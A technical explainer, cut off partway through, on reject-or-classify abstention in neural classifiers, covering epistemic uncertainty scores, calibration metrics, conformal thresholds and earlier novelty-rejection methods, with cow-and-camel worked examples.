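# Reject-or-classify: abstaining on an epistemic uncertainty threshold, and what it does to confidence, calibration and log-likelihood

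## Classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Some classifiers can also decline to choose a class, often so that a person can look at the input instead. Engineers have studied this option since at least 1957, when C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters. It matters most where a wrong answer can do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis or driving. A common approach today is the reject-or-classify rule, which abstains when a score of the classifier's epistemic uncertainty about an input reaches a threshold and otherwise classifies as usual.

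*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) gives the example of a neural network trained on photographs of cows and camels. The network is shown a photograph of a cow so blurred that it could be either animal, and then one of a screwdriver. Declining to answer looks reasonable for the cow because the photograph doesn't settle which class is right, and for the screwdriver because neither class is.

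### From logits to probabilities

For each input $x$ the network computes one real number per class, the logit. A higher logit means stronger support for that class. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so a further step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. With $c$ classes and logits $z_1,\dots,z_c$, the probability of class $j$ is

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{c}e^{z_k}}.$$

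Suppose a sharp photograph of a cow gives logits of 4 for "cow" and 1 for "camel", and a blurred one gives 1.0 and 1.4. The softmax turns the first pair into probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the second into 0.40 and 0.60, so the network wrongly assigns a somewhat higher probability to "camel" for the blurred photograph. The confidence is the largest probability in the output, which is 0.95 for the sharp photograph and 0.60 for the blurred one.

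The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −4 and −7 also give 0.95 and 0.05, although both animals have far weaker support than before. Because the two probabilities must add to one, no pair of them can mean "neither". The closest is 0.5 and 0.5, but for a screwdriver this would wrongly mean that it is either a cow or a camel, with equal probability.

Networks often give confidences that are too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularised a simple remedy called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. At $T=1$ nothing changes. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in the sharp cow from 0.95 to 0.82 and in the blurred one from 0.60 to 0.55. As $T$ grows, the probabilities approach $1/c$ each, and as it shrinks towards zero, the top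 class's probability approaches 1. Engineers choose the $T$ that maximises the likelihood of the labels on examples kept out of training. Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, because the order of the classes stays the same.

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the test inputs. For the cow-and-camel network, these examples are more cows and camels. They show how often the network confuses the two animals but give no information about screwdrivers.

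### Inputs from elsewhere

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, in which case it belongs to one of the known classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. In work on abstention, OOD usually has the narrower meaning of an input that belongs to none of the known classes, like the screwdriver.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier work had not defined OOD mathematically, and they supplied a definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for detecting OOD inputs. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. Their definition applies to pairs of input and label, so an input can be OOD because of its label alone. For example, a llama is OOD for the cow-and-camel network no matter how much it looks like a camel.

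The llama is an example of near OOD, a new class whose members resemble those of the known classes. Far-OOD inputs also differ in general appearance, and detectors usually catch them more easily. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as "airplane" and "bird", Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near OOD, and digits, textures and landscapes as far OOD. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for such a clean division by meaning, so they sort the outside datasets by how well existing detectors perform on them. This is practical, but it means that detectors do worse on near OOD in the ImageNet tests by construction.

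In covariate shift, by contrast, the classes are still the known ones but their appearance changes, through lighting, style or image quality. The blurred cow is an example if all the training photographs were sharp. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that earlier tests either left such inputs out or treated them as OOD, and argued that this defeats the purpose of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training examples. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues likewise counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID, since a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a known class. A system that declines every unfamiliar-looking cow would do badly on this benchmark even if it also declined every screwdriver.

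### Two kinds of uncertainty

The doubt about the blurred cow is mostly aleatoric uncertainty, which is doubt about the label that more training data would not remove. A million more photographs with the same blur would teach the network how often such a picture shows a cow, perhaps 60% of the time, but the doubt about this one would remain. More information about this particular animal, such as a second photograph, would help. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, makes the general point that measuring additional features can reduce doubt that more examples of the same sort cannot.

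With the screwdriver the trouble is epistemic uncertainty, doubt that comes from lack of knowledge and that more data could reduce. The network has seen nothing like this object. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz connect the two terms to two factors of the ID probability density,

$$p(x,y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x).$$

The first factor, $p(y\mid x)$, describes how the label $y$ varies for a given input and is associated with aleatoric uncertainty. The second, $p(x)$, describes how common such inputs are, and low values correspond to high epistemic uncertainty. A blurred image of a cow can have a moderate $p(x)$ and a $p(y\mid x)$ spread over several labels, while an image of a screwdriver has a $p(x)$ close to zero.

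The distinction is less clean than the two images suggest. A blurred cow raises both kinds of uncertainty if the training set contained no blurred pictures. The definition of epistemic uncertainty is also in dispute. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) collects several definitions that contradict one another, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition and the usual measure do not always agree.

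### The problem with one extra class

Evaluating an abstaining classifier requires a correct label for OOD inputs, such as the screwdriver. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz add an extra class, number $c+1$, which means "none of the known classes", and assign it to every OOD input. The cow-and-camel network has $c=2$, so the extended system must output three probabilities, for "cow", "camel" and "none".

During testing the system faces a mixture. If $\omega$ is the share of OOD inputs, the test distribution is

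$$P_{\text{test}}=(1-\omega)\,P_{\text{in}}+\omega\,P_{\text{out}},$$

and nobody tells the system what $\omega$ is or which inputs come from which part. The training set contains ID examples only. Some methods do train on a collection of outside images, and Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as the outside classes in training and testing do not overlap, but Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz exclude it.

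No training example has the label "none", so a network that fits its training data as well as possible will give "none" a probability of zero on every input. The system therefore has to get its value for "none" from another source, which in the reject-or-classify rule is the epistemic score.

### Measuring the probabilities

Suppose that an extended system has by some means produced the following outputs for three test images.

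| Image | "cow" | "camel" | "none" | Confidence | Top class correct? | Minus log of the true label's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cow | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 | yes | 0.07 |
| Blurred cow | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.54 | no | 1.02 |
| Screwdriver | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.87 | yes | 0.14 |

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat y$ for the predicted class and $\hat p$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

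$$P(\hat y=y\mid \hat p=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p.$$

No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$, so the expected calibration error (ECE) groups the predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence. For each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and it weights the gap by the bin's share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

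With five bins, the sharp cow and the screwdriver both fall in the top bin, from 0.8 to 1. Their average confidence is 0.90 and their accuracy is 1, so the gap is 0.10. The blurred cow is the only one in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6. Its confidence is 0.54 and its accuracy is 0, so the gap is 0.54. The ECE is therefore ⅔ × 0.10 + ⅓ × 0.54, or about 0.25.

Three images are far too few for a reliable estimate. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and thousands of images, and measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz define the ECE differently, weighting every confidence level equally, whereas the binned form gives more weight to levels that occur more often.

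A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. If half the photographs show cows and half show camels, a program that answers "cow" with confidence 0.5 every time has an ECE of zero. Most evaluations therefore also report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which looks at the probability of the true label $y_i$ for each input:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

For the three images this is (0.07 + 1.02 + 0.14) / 3, or about 0.41, using natural logarithms. The blurred cow accounts for most of it. This quantity is also called cross-entropy and is the usual training loss for classifiers.

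### Why the logarithm favours honest probabilities

A forecaster looks at the blurred picture and believes that it shows a camel with probability 0.6. She must report a number $p$ as her probability that it is a camel. One possible penalty is one minus the probability she gave to the true animal. Her expected penalty is then 0.48 if she reports 0.6 but only 0.40 if she reports 1, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

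Under the logarithmic score she expects to pay

$$-0.6\log p-0.4\log(1-p).$$

The slope of this expression is zero only at $p=0.6$, where the expected penalty is 0.67. Reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.69, and reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.98. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, as here, the forecaster's true belief is always her single best report. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory. For the logarithmic score, the extra penalty she expects from a false report is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A classifier therefore reaches the lowest possible NLL, on average over many inputs, only by reporting the true conditional probabilities.

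The NLL penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. If the classifier assigned the true label a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3, and each further tenfold drop in that probability adds another 2.3. At a probability of zero the penalty is infinite, and because the NLL is an average, a single such case makes the whole average infinite.

A scoring rule can reward honest probabilities without penalizing errors as severely as the logarithmic score does. The Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is also strictly proper and never exceeds 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score for cases where the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters. Whether a screwdriver among cows is such a case depends on what happens after the system gets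 it wrong.

Treating every probability below some floor, say 0.001, as equal to the floor keeps the logarithmic score finite. However, *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that the floored score is no longer proper. Someone who believes that an outcome has probability 0.0005 does better to report zero, because the penalty if the outcome happens is the same and the reward if it does not is slightly larger.

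### Decisions and probabilities

For each input, an abstaining system can output a decision ("cow", "camel" or decline to answer) or a probability for each of those three outcomes. The probabilities can't be recovered from the decision, but anyone who has the probabilities and knows how serious each kind of mistake is can work out a decision from them. Users who weigh the mistakes differently can reach different decisions from the same probabilities.

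Good decisions are also weak evidence of good probabilities. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that a score computed from the yes-or-no decision alone depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

Whether a user needs a decision or a probability depends on the job. A wildlife warden with 10,000 photographs may only want to know which ones to look at herself, and a decision is enough for that. If she wants to estimate how many of the photographs show camels, she can add up the probabilities of "camel". Suppose that probability should be 0.4 for each of 500 blurred photographs. Together they should add 200 camels to the estimate. If the system abstains on all 500 and records each refusal as a probability of one for "none", they add no camels, even though sending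 them to the warden may have been right.

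## How the rule is built

An engineer can add the reject-or-classify rule to an existing classifier, because the rule needs only the classifier's probabilities, an epistemic uncertainty score and a threshold. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz write it in a few lines of code. The full procedure has six steps.

1. Train the classifier on ID examples in the usual way.
2. Calibrate it with temperature scaling on held-out ID examples.
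3. Choose an epistemic score $u(x)$ that is higher for inputs less like the training data. One option is the distance from the input to its nearest training examples, measured in the network's internal representation.
4. Compute $u$ for held-out ID examples. This step needs no labels.
5. Set the threshold $\theta$ so that a chosen share of these scores fall below it. The usual share is 95%, which makes $\theta$ their 95th percentile.
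6. For each new input, reject if $u(x)\ge\theta$ and classify otherwise.

No step uses an OOD example. With the entry for "none" in last place, the output is

$$
s(x)=\begin{cases}(p_1(x),\dots,p_c(x),\,0) & \text{if } u(x)<\theta,\\[2pt] (0,\dots,0,\,1) & \text{if } u(x)\ge\theta.\end{cases}
$$

Suppose the cow-and-camel network has a temperature of 2 and a threshold of 7.2. The sharp cow has probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, and its epistemic score is 3.1. This is below the threshold, so the output is (0.82, 0.18, 0). The screwdriver has logits of 2.5 and 0.5, which become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Its score of 11.8 is above the threshold, so the rule discards both probabilities and outputs (0, 0, 1).

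The output jumps at the threshold. The blurred cow has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. With a score of 7.1, its output is (0.45, 0.55, 0), and with a score of 7.3 it is (0, 0, 1), the same as with a score of 100.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of abstaining models, sorts them by how the part that rejects relates to the part that predicts. A separate rejector filters inputs before they reach the classifier. It works with any classifier, avoids running the classifier on inputs it rejects, and makes it clear why an input got no answer, but it can't learn from the classifier's mistakes. A dependent rejector uses the classifier's output or internal state. Most epistemic scores for neural networks fall in this group, since they are computed from the network's logits or internal representation. Step 6 still compares only $u(x)$ with the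 threshold, so if a cow's score is 7.3, the decision is the same even if the network recognises it with a probability of 0.99.

### What the 95th percentile guarantees

Suppose the engineer has 200 held-out photographs of cows and camels and sorts them by epistemic score. The score of a new ID photograph can fall in any of 201 positions: below all 200, between two neighbours, or above all of them. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, each position is equally likely. Ten positions lie above the 191st smallest score, so setting $\theta$ to that score makes the rule reject a new ID photograph with probability 10/201, or 4.98%.

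This argument assumes only that the 201 photographs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The scores can have any distribution, and the network can be good or bad.

For $n$ held-out inputs and a rejection rate of at most $\alpha$, the same reasoning puts $\theta$ at the score with rank

$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil,$$

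counting from the smallest and rounding up. This is the threshold of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn the ranks of held-out scores into guarantees. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents it as a way to limit false positives in outlier detection. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses it to set the OOD threshold of a safety filter.

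A plain 95th percentile would take the 190th of the 200 scores instead of the 191st, giving an average rejection rate of 11/201, or 5.47%. The difference matters only for small samples. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots that takes its threshold from held-out normal runs, uses the uncorrected percentile and so treats its error level as approximate.

| Held-out inputs | Rank of $\theta$ | Average rejection rate | Standard deviation | Average rate without the correction |
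|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 4.8% | 4.5 points | 9.5% |
| 200 | 191 | 5.0% | 1.5 points | 5.5% |
| 2,000 | 1,901 | 5.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0% |
| 25,000 | 23,751 | 5.0% | 0.14 points | 5.0% |

If the threshold is chosen by ranking the uncertainties of held-out inputs, at least 19 inputs are needed to keep the average rejection rate at or below 5%, unless the rule never rejects anything.

The averages in the table run over many possible held-out sets, but an engineer normally has one. If it happens to contain few unusual cows, $\theta$ comes out too low and stays too low for every later photograph. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, work out how much the true rejection rate varies for this reason. If $\ell$ positions lie above the threshold, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$. Its mean is $r=\ell/(n+1)$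 and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n+2}}.$$

For 200 photographs, $\ell$ is 10. The true rate is then between 3% and 8% for nearly nine in ten held-out sets, and above 5% for about 45% of all held-out sets.

An engineer who wants more certainty can raise the threshold. With $\theta$ at the 195th smallest of 200 scores, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% drops from 45% to about 6%. The rule then rejects only 3% of ID photographs on average, but it will also catch fewer screwdrivers. Bates and colleagues construct a version of this safeguard that holds for all thresholds at once. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises earlier OOD detectors for offering a guarantee that holds only on average, and calculates how many held-out inputs a stronger guarantee needs.

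Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz split ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into two halves, choose the threshold and temperature on one, and test on the other. With 25,000 photographs in each half, the sampling error is negligible. A 5% rejection rate still means rejecting about 1,250 of the ID test photographs. Each rejection counts as an error because the photograph's true label is one of the known classes, so the rule's accuracy on ID inputs can't exceed about 95% even with a perfect classifier.

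### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only ID inputs. If an engineer replaced the epistemic score with a random number, the rule would still reject 5% of cows and camels, as intended, but it would also reject only 5% of screwdrivers. A good score would reject far more of them, but held-out photographs of cows and camels are not enough to measure how many. The "95" in "95th percentile" is therefore the share of ID inputs that the rule accepts, though it is easy to mistake for the share of out-of-distribution inputs that it rejects.

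The 5% rejection rate on ID inputs is an average over all classes. If 90% of the photographs show cows and 10% show camels, the rule could reject 3% of the cows and 23% of the camels and still reject 5% overall. This can happen when camels vary more in appearance or when the training set contains few of them.

The guarantee does not hold under covariate shift. If the camera moves to a foggy valley, the animals are the same, but the photographs are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones. Their scores will probably be higher, and the rule may reject far more than 5% of them. The engineer can restore the rate by setting a new threshold on foggy photographs, if she has enough of them. But the new threshold will be higher, so the rule may accept some screwdrivers that it used to reject.

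A subtler failure occurs when the held-out examples also help to build the score. In the ImageNet experiments, three of the four scores give nearly the same ID error rate on both halves of the data, differing by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. For the fourth, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, the error rises from 24.9% on the half used to set the threshold to 34.1% on the other. Chance can't plausibly produce a nine-point gap between random halves of 25,000 photographs. Such a gap would appear if the class averages were computed from the first half, because its photographs would then lie closer to the averages than new ones do, making the threshold too low for new photographs. Setting $\theta$ on the training set carries the same risk, because the network has already learned to fit those examples.

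OOD inputs among the held-out examples cause the opposite error, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains. Suppose five of the 200 photographs show screwdrivers and have the five highest scores. The 191st smallest score now has only four cows or camels above it. The rule therefore rejects about 2.6% of new ID photographs instead of 5%, but it also lets more screwdrivers through because the threshold is higher.

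### Other ways to set the threshold

A conformal test can express the same comparison as a p-value. With $n$ held-out inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:u(x_i)\ge u(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If four of the 200 held-out photographs have scores at least as high as the screwdriver's, its p-value is 5/201, or about 0.025. Rejecting whenever $p(x)\le 0.05$ is the same as using the conformal threshold. The p-value also provides a common scale, since 0.025 has the same meaning for every epistemic score, while a raw score of 11.8 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the held-out scores.

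The p-values also help limit the false discovery rate, which here is the share of rejected photographs that show a cow or camel. A fixed percentile does not limit this share. Suppose 100 of a warden's 10,000 photographs show something other than a cow or camel. The 5% threshold rejects about 495 of the other 9,900. Even if it also rejects all 100, 83% of the photographs it sends her show cows and camels. She may prefer a lower share if her time is scarce.

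Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can do so on average with conformal p-values. It sorts the p-values of all $m$ test inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and rejects the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. The cutoff now depends on the whole batch and rises when many inputs have small p-values.

This procedure needs a large held-out set. With 200 held-out photographs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201. To keep the false discovery rate at 5% among 10,000 photographs, the procedure could reject any of them only if nearly 1,000 scored higher than every held-out photograph. With 25,000 held-out photographs, eight would be enough.

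All the p-values are computed from the same held-out set, so their errors are linked. Fisher's method, a classical test for whether a batch contains any outliers at all, combines the p-values as if they were independent. Bates and colleagues show that with large samples and three test inputs for every held-out one, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. They also give a corrected version of the test.

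Another approach gives each class its own threshold. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* that some classes are more spread out than others in the network's internal representation. A single threshold can therefore reject ordinary members of a varied class and accept inputs that don't belong to a compact class but lie near it. In their method, SPADE, the network first predicts a class. SPADE then measures the distance from the input to its nearest neighbours in that class, and abstains if the distance is extreme for that class.

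To decide what is extreme, SPADE uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods. For each class it keeps only the distances above some high level $t$ and fits a curve to the amounts $z$ by which they exceed it. Under mild conditions, and for a high enough $t$, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution,

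$$P(Z-t\le z\mid Z>t)=1-\left(1+\frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi\neq 0$ the heaviness of the tail. A fitted curve can supply thresholds that ranks cannot. For a rejection rate of 0.1%, for example, the conformal method needs at least 999 held-out inputs, and few classes have so many. In exchange, the result depends on how well the curve fits.

SPADE fits its curve only to distances above $t$, so a 5% level refers to the most extreme 5% of those distances. If a tenth of a class lies above $t$, the rule rejects about 0.5% of the class. SPADE also computes the distances from the training examples, which may lie closer together than new examples do. That would raise the true rejection rate.

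On ImageNet, Atienza and colleagues find that SPADE detects OOD inputs slightly less well overall than the nearest-neighbour distance with no fitted curve. They suggest this is because each per-class curve is fitted to ten to a hundred times less data. SPADE holds up better, though, when only a small part of the training set is available. Both comparisons measure how well the scores rank OOD inputs above ID ones, so they don't test whether the per-class thresholds reject the intended share of each class.

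### A rule with two thresholds

The reject-or-classify rule accepts the blurred cow if its epistemic score is low, even when the network gives the two animals nearly equal probabilities. A second threshold, on confidence, can reject such cases. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses both thresholds for astronomical transients, objects such as supernovae that appear or change brightness within a short time. ASTRANet sorts their spectra into seven classes and is meant to flag those that fit none of them. It is still being prepared for production.

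An ensemble of six networks supplies the class probabilities. A further model combines 16 measures of unfamiliarity into one anomaly score, which plays the part of $u(x)$. The system then chooses among three actions:

- If the anomaly score is at or above its 95th percentile on ordinary spectra, it raises an alert, whatever the confidence.
- If the anomaly score is lower but the confidence is below its 10th percentile, it abstains and passes the spectrum to a person.
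- Otherwise it commits to the predicted class.

On a test set of 3,396 ordinary spectra, dropping the least confident 10% raises accuracy from 86.6% to 91.2%, and dropping the least confident 30% would raise it to 97.2%. Of the spectra in the dropped 10%, 72% have an anomaly score below the alert threshold. The confidence and anomaly thresholds therefore reject mostly different inputs, and together they reject roughly 12% of ordinary spectra.

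The anomaly threshold is meant to catch confident mistakes. Blazars, galaxies with a jet of matter pointing towards Earth, are not among the seven classes. The networks labelled 10 of 11 blazar spectra as cataclysmic variables, a type of double star, with an average confidence of 0.79. All six networks gave one of these spectra that label, with an average probability of 0.93. A confidence threshold would have accepted this classification, but the spectrum's anomaly score had a p-value of 0.046, just low enough for an alert at the 5% level.

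In Sasli and colleagues' strictest test, the system flagged 82.4% of rare objects at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which does not support their claim that the combined rule finds 100%. They tested it on 289 spectra from 11 rare classes that the classifier had not trained on, and checked each spectrum with a detector built without it. The system flagged 5 of the 11 blazars and 4 of 10 calcium-rich transients, which closely resemble a known type of supernova.

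Before the test, the researchers fine-tuned the networks on other spectra from the same rare classes. The detection rate was 82.4% with this step and 34.3% without it. The higher figure therefore doesn't show how well ASTRANet would flag a kind of object whose spectra nobody has yet collected.

Separate thresholds for each predicted class proved hard to set on small samples. With a target rejection rate of 2.5%, ASTRANet rejected 21% of the ordinary spectra it had labelled as tidal disruption events, in which a black hole tears a star apart. Sasli and colleagues attribute this to the calibration sample, which had only 42 such spectra. A sample of that size would rarely produce so large an error by itself, so a departure from exchangeability may also have contributed.

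They also mistakenly interpret one minus the conformal p-value as a calibrated probability that the predicted class is wrong. For ordinary spectra, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one minus the p-value averages 0.5, but the classifier is wrong on only about 13% of them. The p-value is the share of ordinary spectra that look at least as strange as the one being classified. That is enough to set a threshold, but converting it to a probability of error would also require knowing how common rare objects are and how strange they usually look.

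### Earlier rules for unfamiliar inputs

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz credit the reject-or-classify rule to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, but Chow put the threshold on the probability of the most likely class, as ASTRANet does when it abstains. Such a rule rejects the blurred cow but can accept the screwdriver. Hendrickx and colleagues call Chow's approach ambiguity rejection. Their term for rejecting inputs that differ too much from the training data is novelty rejection, which they trace to work by Bernard Dubuisson and others from 1985 onwards. It is also called outlier or distance rejection.

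The idea dates back to at least the early 1970s, when Swain's note *Pattern Recognition* described LARSYS, a Purdue University program that identified crops and other land cover from airborne or satellite measurements. LARSYS had to assign every point on the ground to one of its training classes, even points on roads, fence lines and farmsteads that belonged to none of them. Swain observed that such points usually had a very low probability density under every class, so a user could remove many of them by rejecting low-density points, while losing only a very small percentage of the points that did belong to a class. The 95th-percentile rule likewise rejects a small percentage of inputs that belong to a class to remove many that don't.

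LARSYS modelled each class as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a measurement $x$ it computed the squared Mahalanobis distance to the chosen class,

$$(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

which measures how far $x$ lies from the class average relative to the spread of the class. If the model is right, this quantity follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measurement. With four measurements, 95% of the points in a class have a value below 9.49, so a user willing to lose 5% would reject everything above that. Each class could have its own threshold.

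The threshold thus came from a formula rather than held-out data, and the 5% was accurate only to the extent that the distributions were normal. Commercial image software still uses the method. The manual page for Rogue Wave's *IPCLASSIFY Function* gives default chi-square thresholds that classify 95% of the pixels in each class.

In the 1990s researchers applied the idea to neural networks and to the monitoring of machines and patients. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* treats unfamiliar inputs as an important source of error in industrial networks. It relates the novelty of an input to the reliability of the output, and uses oil flow monitoring as its test case. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) modelled normal states as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and looked for epileptic seizures as departures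 from that mixture. To reduce the number of thresholds set by hand, they reused the threshold from training as the boundary for novelty.

By the end of the decade a single system could contain both kinds of rejection. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, had data from one fresh converter and one worn to the legal emission limit. Collecting data on the stages in between would have been too expensive, because ageing a converter takes long runs on an engine bench. Their program rejected a measurement if neither "good" nor "bad" had a probability above 0.7, or if its estimated density under the two known classes was below 0.02.

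They then divided the unfamiliar measurements into regions and gave each its own label, because a converter between the two known states was probably still good and one beyond the worn state was probably worse. They showed that applying a density threshold within such a region is equivalent to adding a class of outliers spread evenly over it, with a prior probability that depends on the threshold. They had not yet measured the false-alarm rate, which they said would first require road and endurance tests.

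## What an epistemic score measures

The reject-or-classify rule works with any score, so whether it rejects the screwdriver depends on what the score measures. Researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for at least three quantities: how rare an input is in the training distribution, how much models that fit the training data disagree about it, and how much the expected error on it would fall with better knowledge. All three tend to be high far from the training data, but one can be high where another is low.

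### Rarity, disagreement and reducible error

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz relate epistemic uncertainty to rarity, meaning a low density $p(x)$. But a rare input can still be easy to classify. A photograph of a cow painted bright blue has a very low density, yet if the animal's shape is clear, every network trained on the data may correctly give "cow" a probability of 0.99. Their predictions would then barely differ, and they would have almost no error left to remove.

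Networks trained on small datasets can disagree strongly even about common inputs. If an engineer trains ten networks, each on a different set of 20 photographs, the networks may give very different probabilities for the same ordinary cow. With 20,000 photographs each, they would probably agree, although the cow is as common as before.

Reducible error is the predictor's expected loss at an input minus that of the best possible predictor, a difference also called regret. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026), a paper on making predictions from scattered drill holes, shows how it relates to disagreement. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true class probabilities and $f_n(x)$ the prediction of a model trained on a random dataset $\mathcal D$ of $n$ examples. With squared error, the average reducible error is

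$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\|f_n(x)-p^*(x)\|^2=\underbrace{\|\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}f_n(x)-p^*(x)\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\|f_n(x)-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}f_n(x)\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Disagreement among retrained models estimates only the variance. Suppose that in every training set the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. All ten networks might then give a cow on a beach probabilities of 0.1 for "cow" and 0.9 for "camel". Because they all make the same error, the variance is zero, but the squared bias is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, out of a possible 2.

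Conversely, ten networks may disagree about a strange photograph while the one in use happens to give the right probabilities. Its reducible error is then zero, although nobody could have known this from the training data. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026) therefore averages the excess loss over every set of true probabilities that remains plausible after training. The result has two parts, the spread among these sets and the gap between their average and the prediction in use. Computing it requires knowing which sets were plausible before training, so it serves as a benchmark on simulated data, not as a score for photographs.

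Whether uncertainty is "reducible" also depends on what one may change. A second photograph of the blurred cow would lower the aleatoric uncertainty. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that extra features also raise epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model is harder to fit.

Young shows that the source of the data also matters. In a constructed example, all training data come from one place, where labels are independent fair coin flips. At a second place, a single hidden coin flip fixes the label. Data from the first place reveal nothing about the hidden flip, however much is collected, so the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty at the second place stays at $\log 2$, its maximum for two outcomes. One observation from the second place reduces it to zero. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more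 of the same data would remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can remove. Much of the uncertainty about screwdrivers is of the second kind, because more examples of cows would not teach the network what a screwdriver is.

### How the common scores work

Most scores use the network's representation of the input, written $\phi(x)$, which is the list of numbers the final layer uses to compute the logits.

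**Maximum logit.** The simplest score reverses the sign of the largest logit:

$$u(x)=-\max_j z_j.$$

The score needs no computation beyond running the classifier. It distinguishes logits of 4 and 1 from logits of −4 and −7, which give the same confidence. But the largest logit can also be low because the picture is bad. In the earlier examples the score is −4 for the sharp cow, −2.5 for the screwdriver and −1.4 for the blurred cow, so any threshold that rejects the screwdriver also rejects the blurred cow. The score also fails to flag inputs from outside the known classes that share strong features with a known class, and it often falls as inputs move very far from the training data.

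**Activation shaping (ASH).** This method simplifies the representation before the final layer uses it. In the version that Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe, it keeps only the $k$ largest entries and sets them all to a constant $a$:

$$\tilde\phi_i(x)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if }\phi_i(x)\text{ is among the }k\text{ largest entries},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

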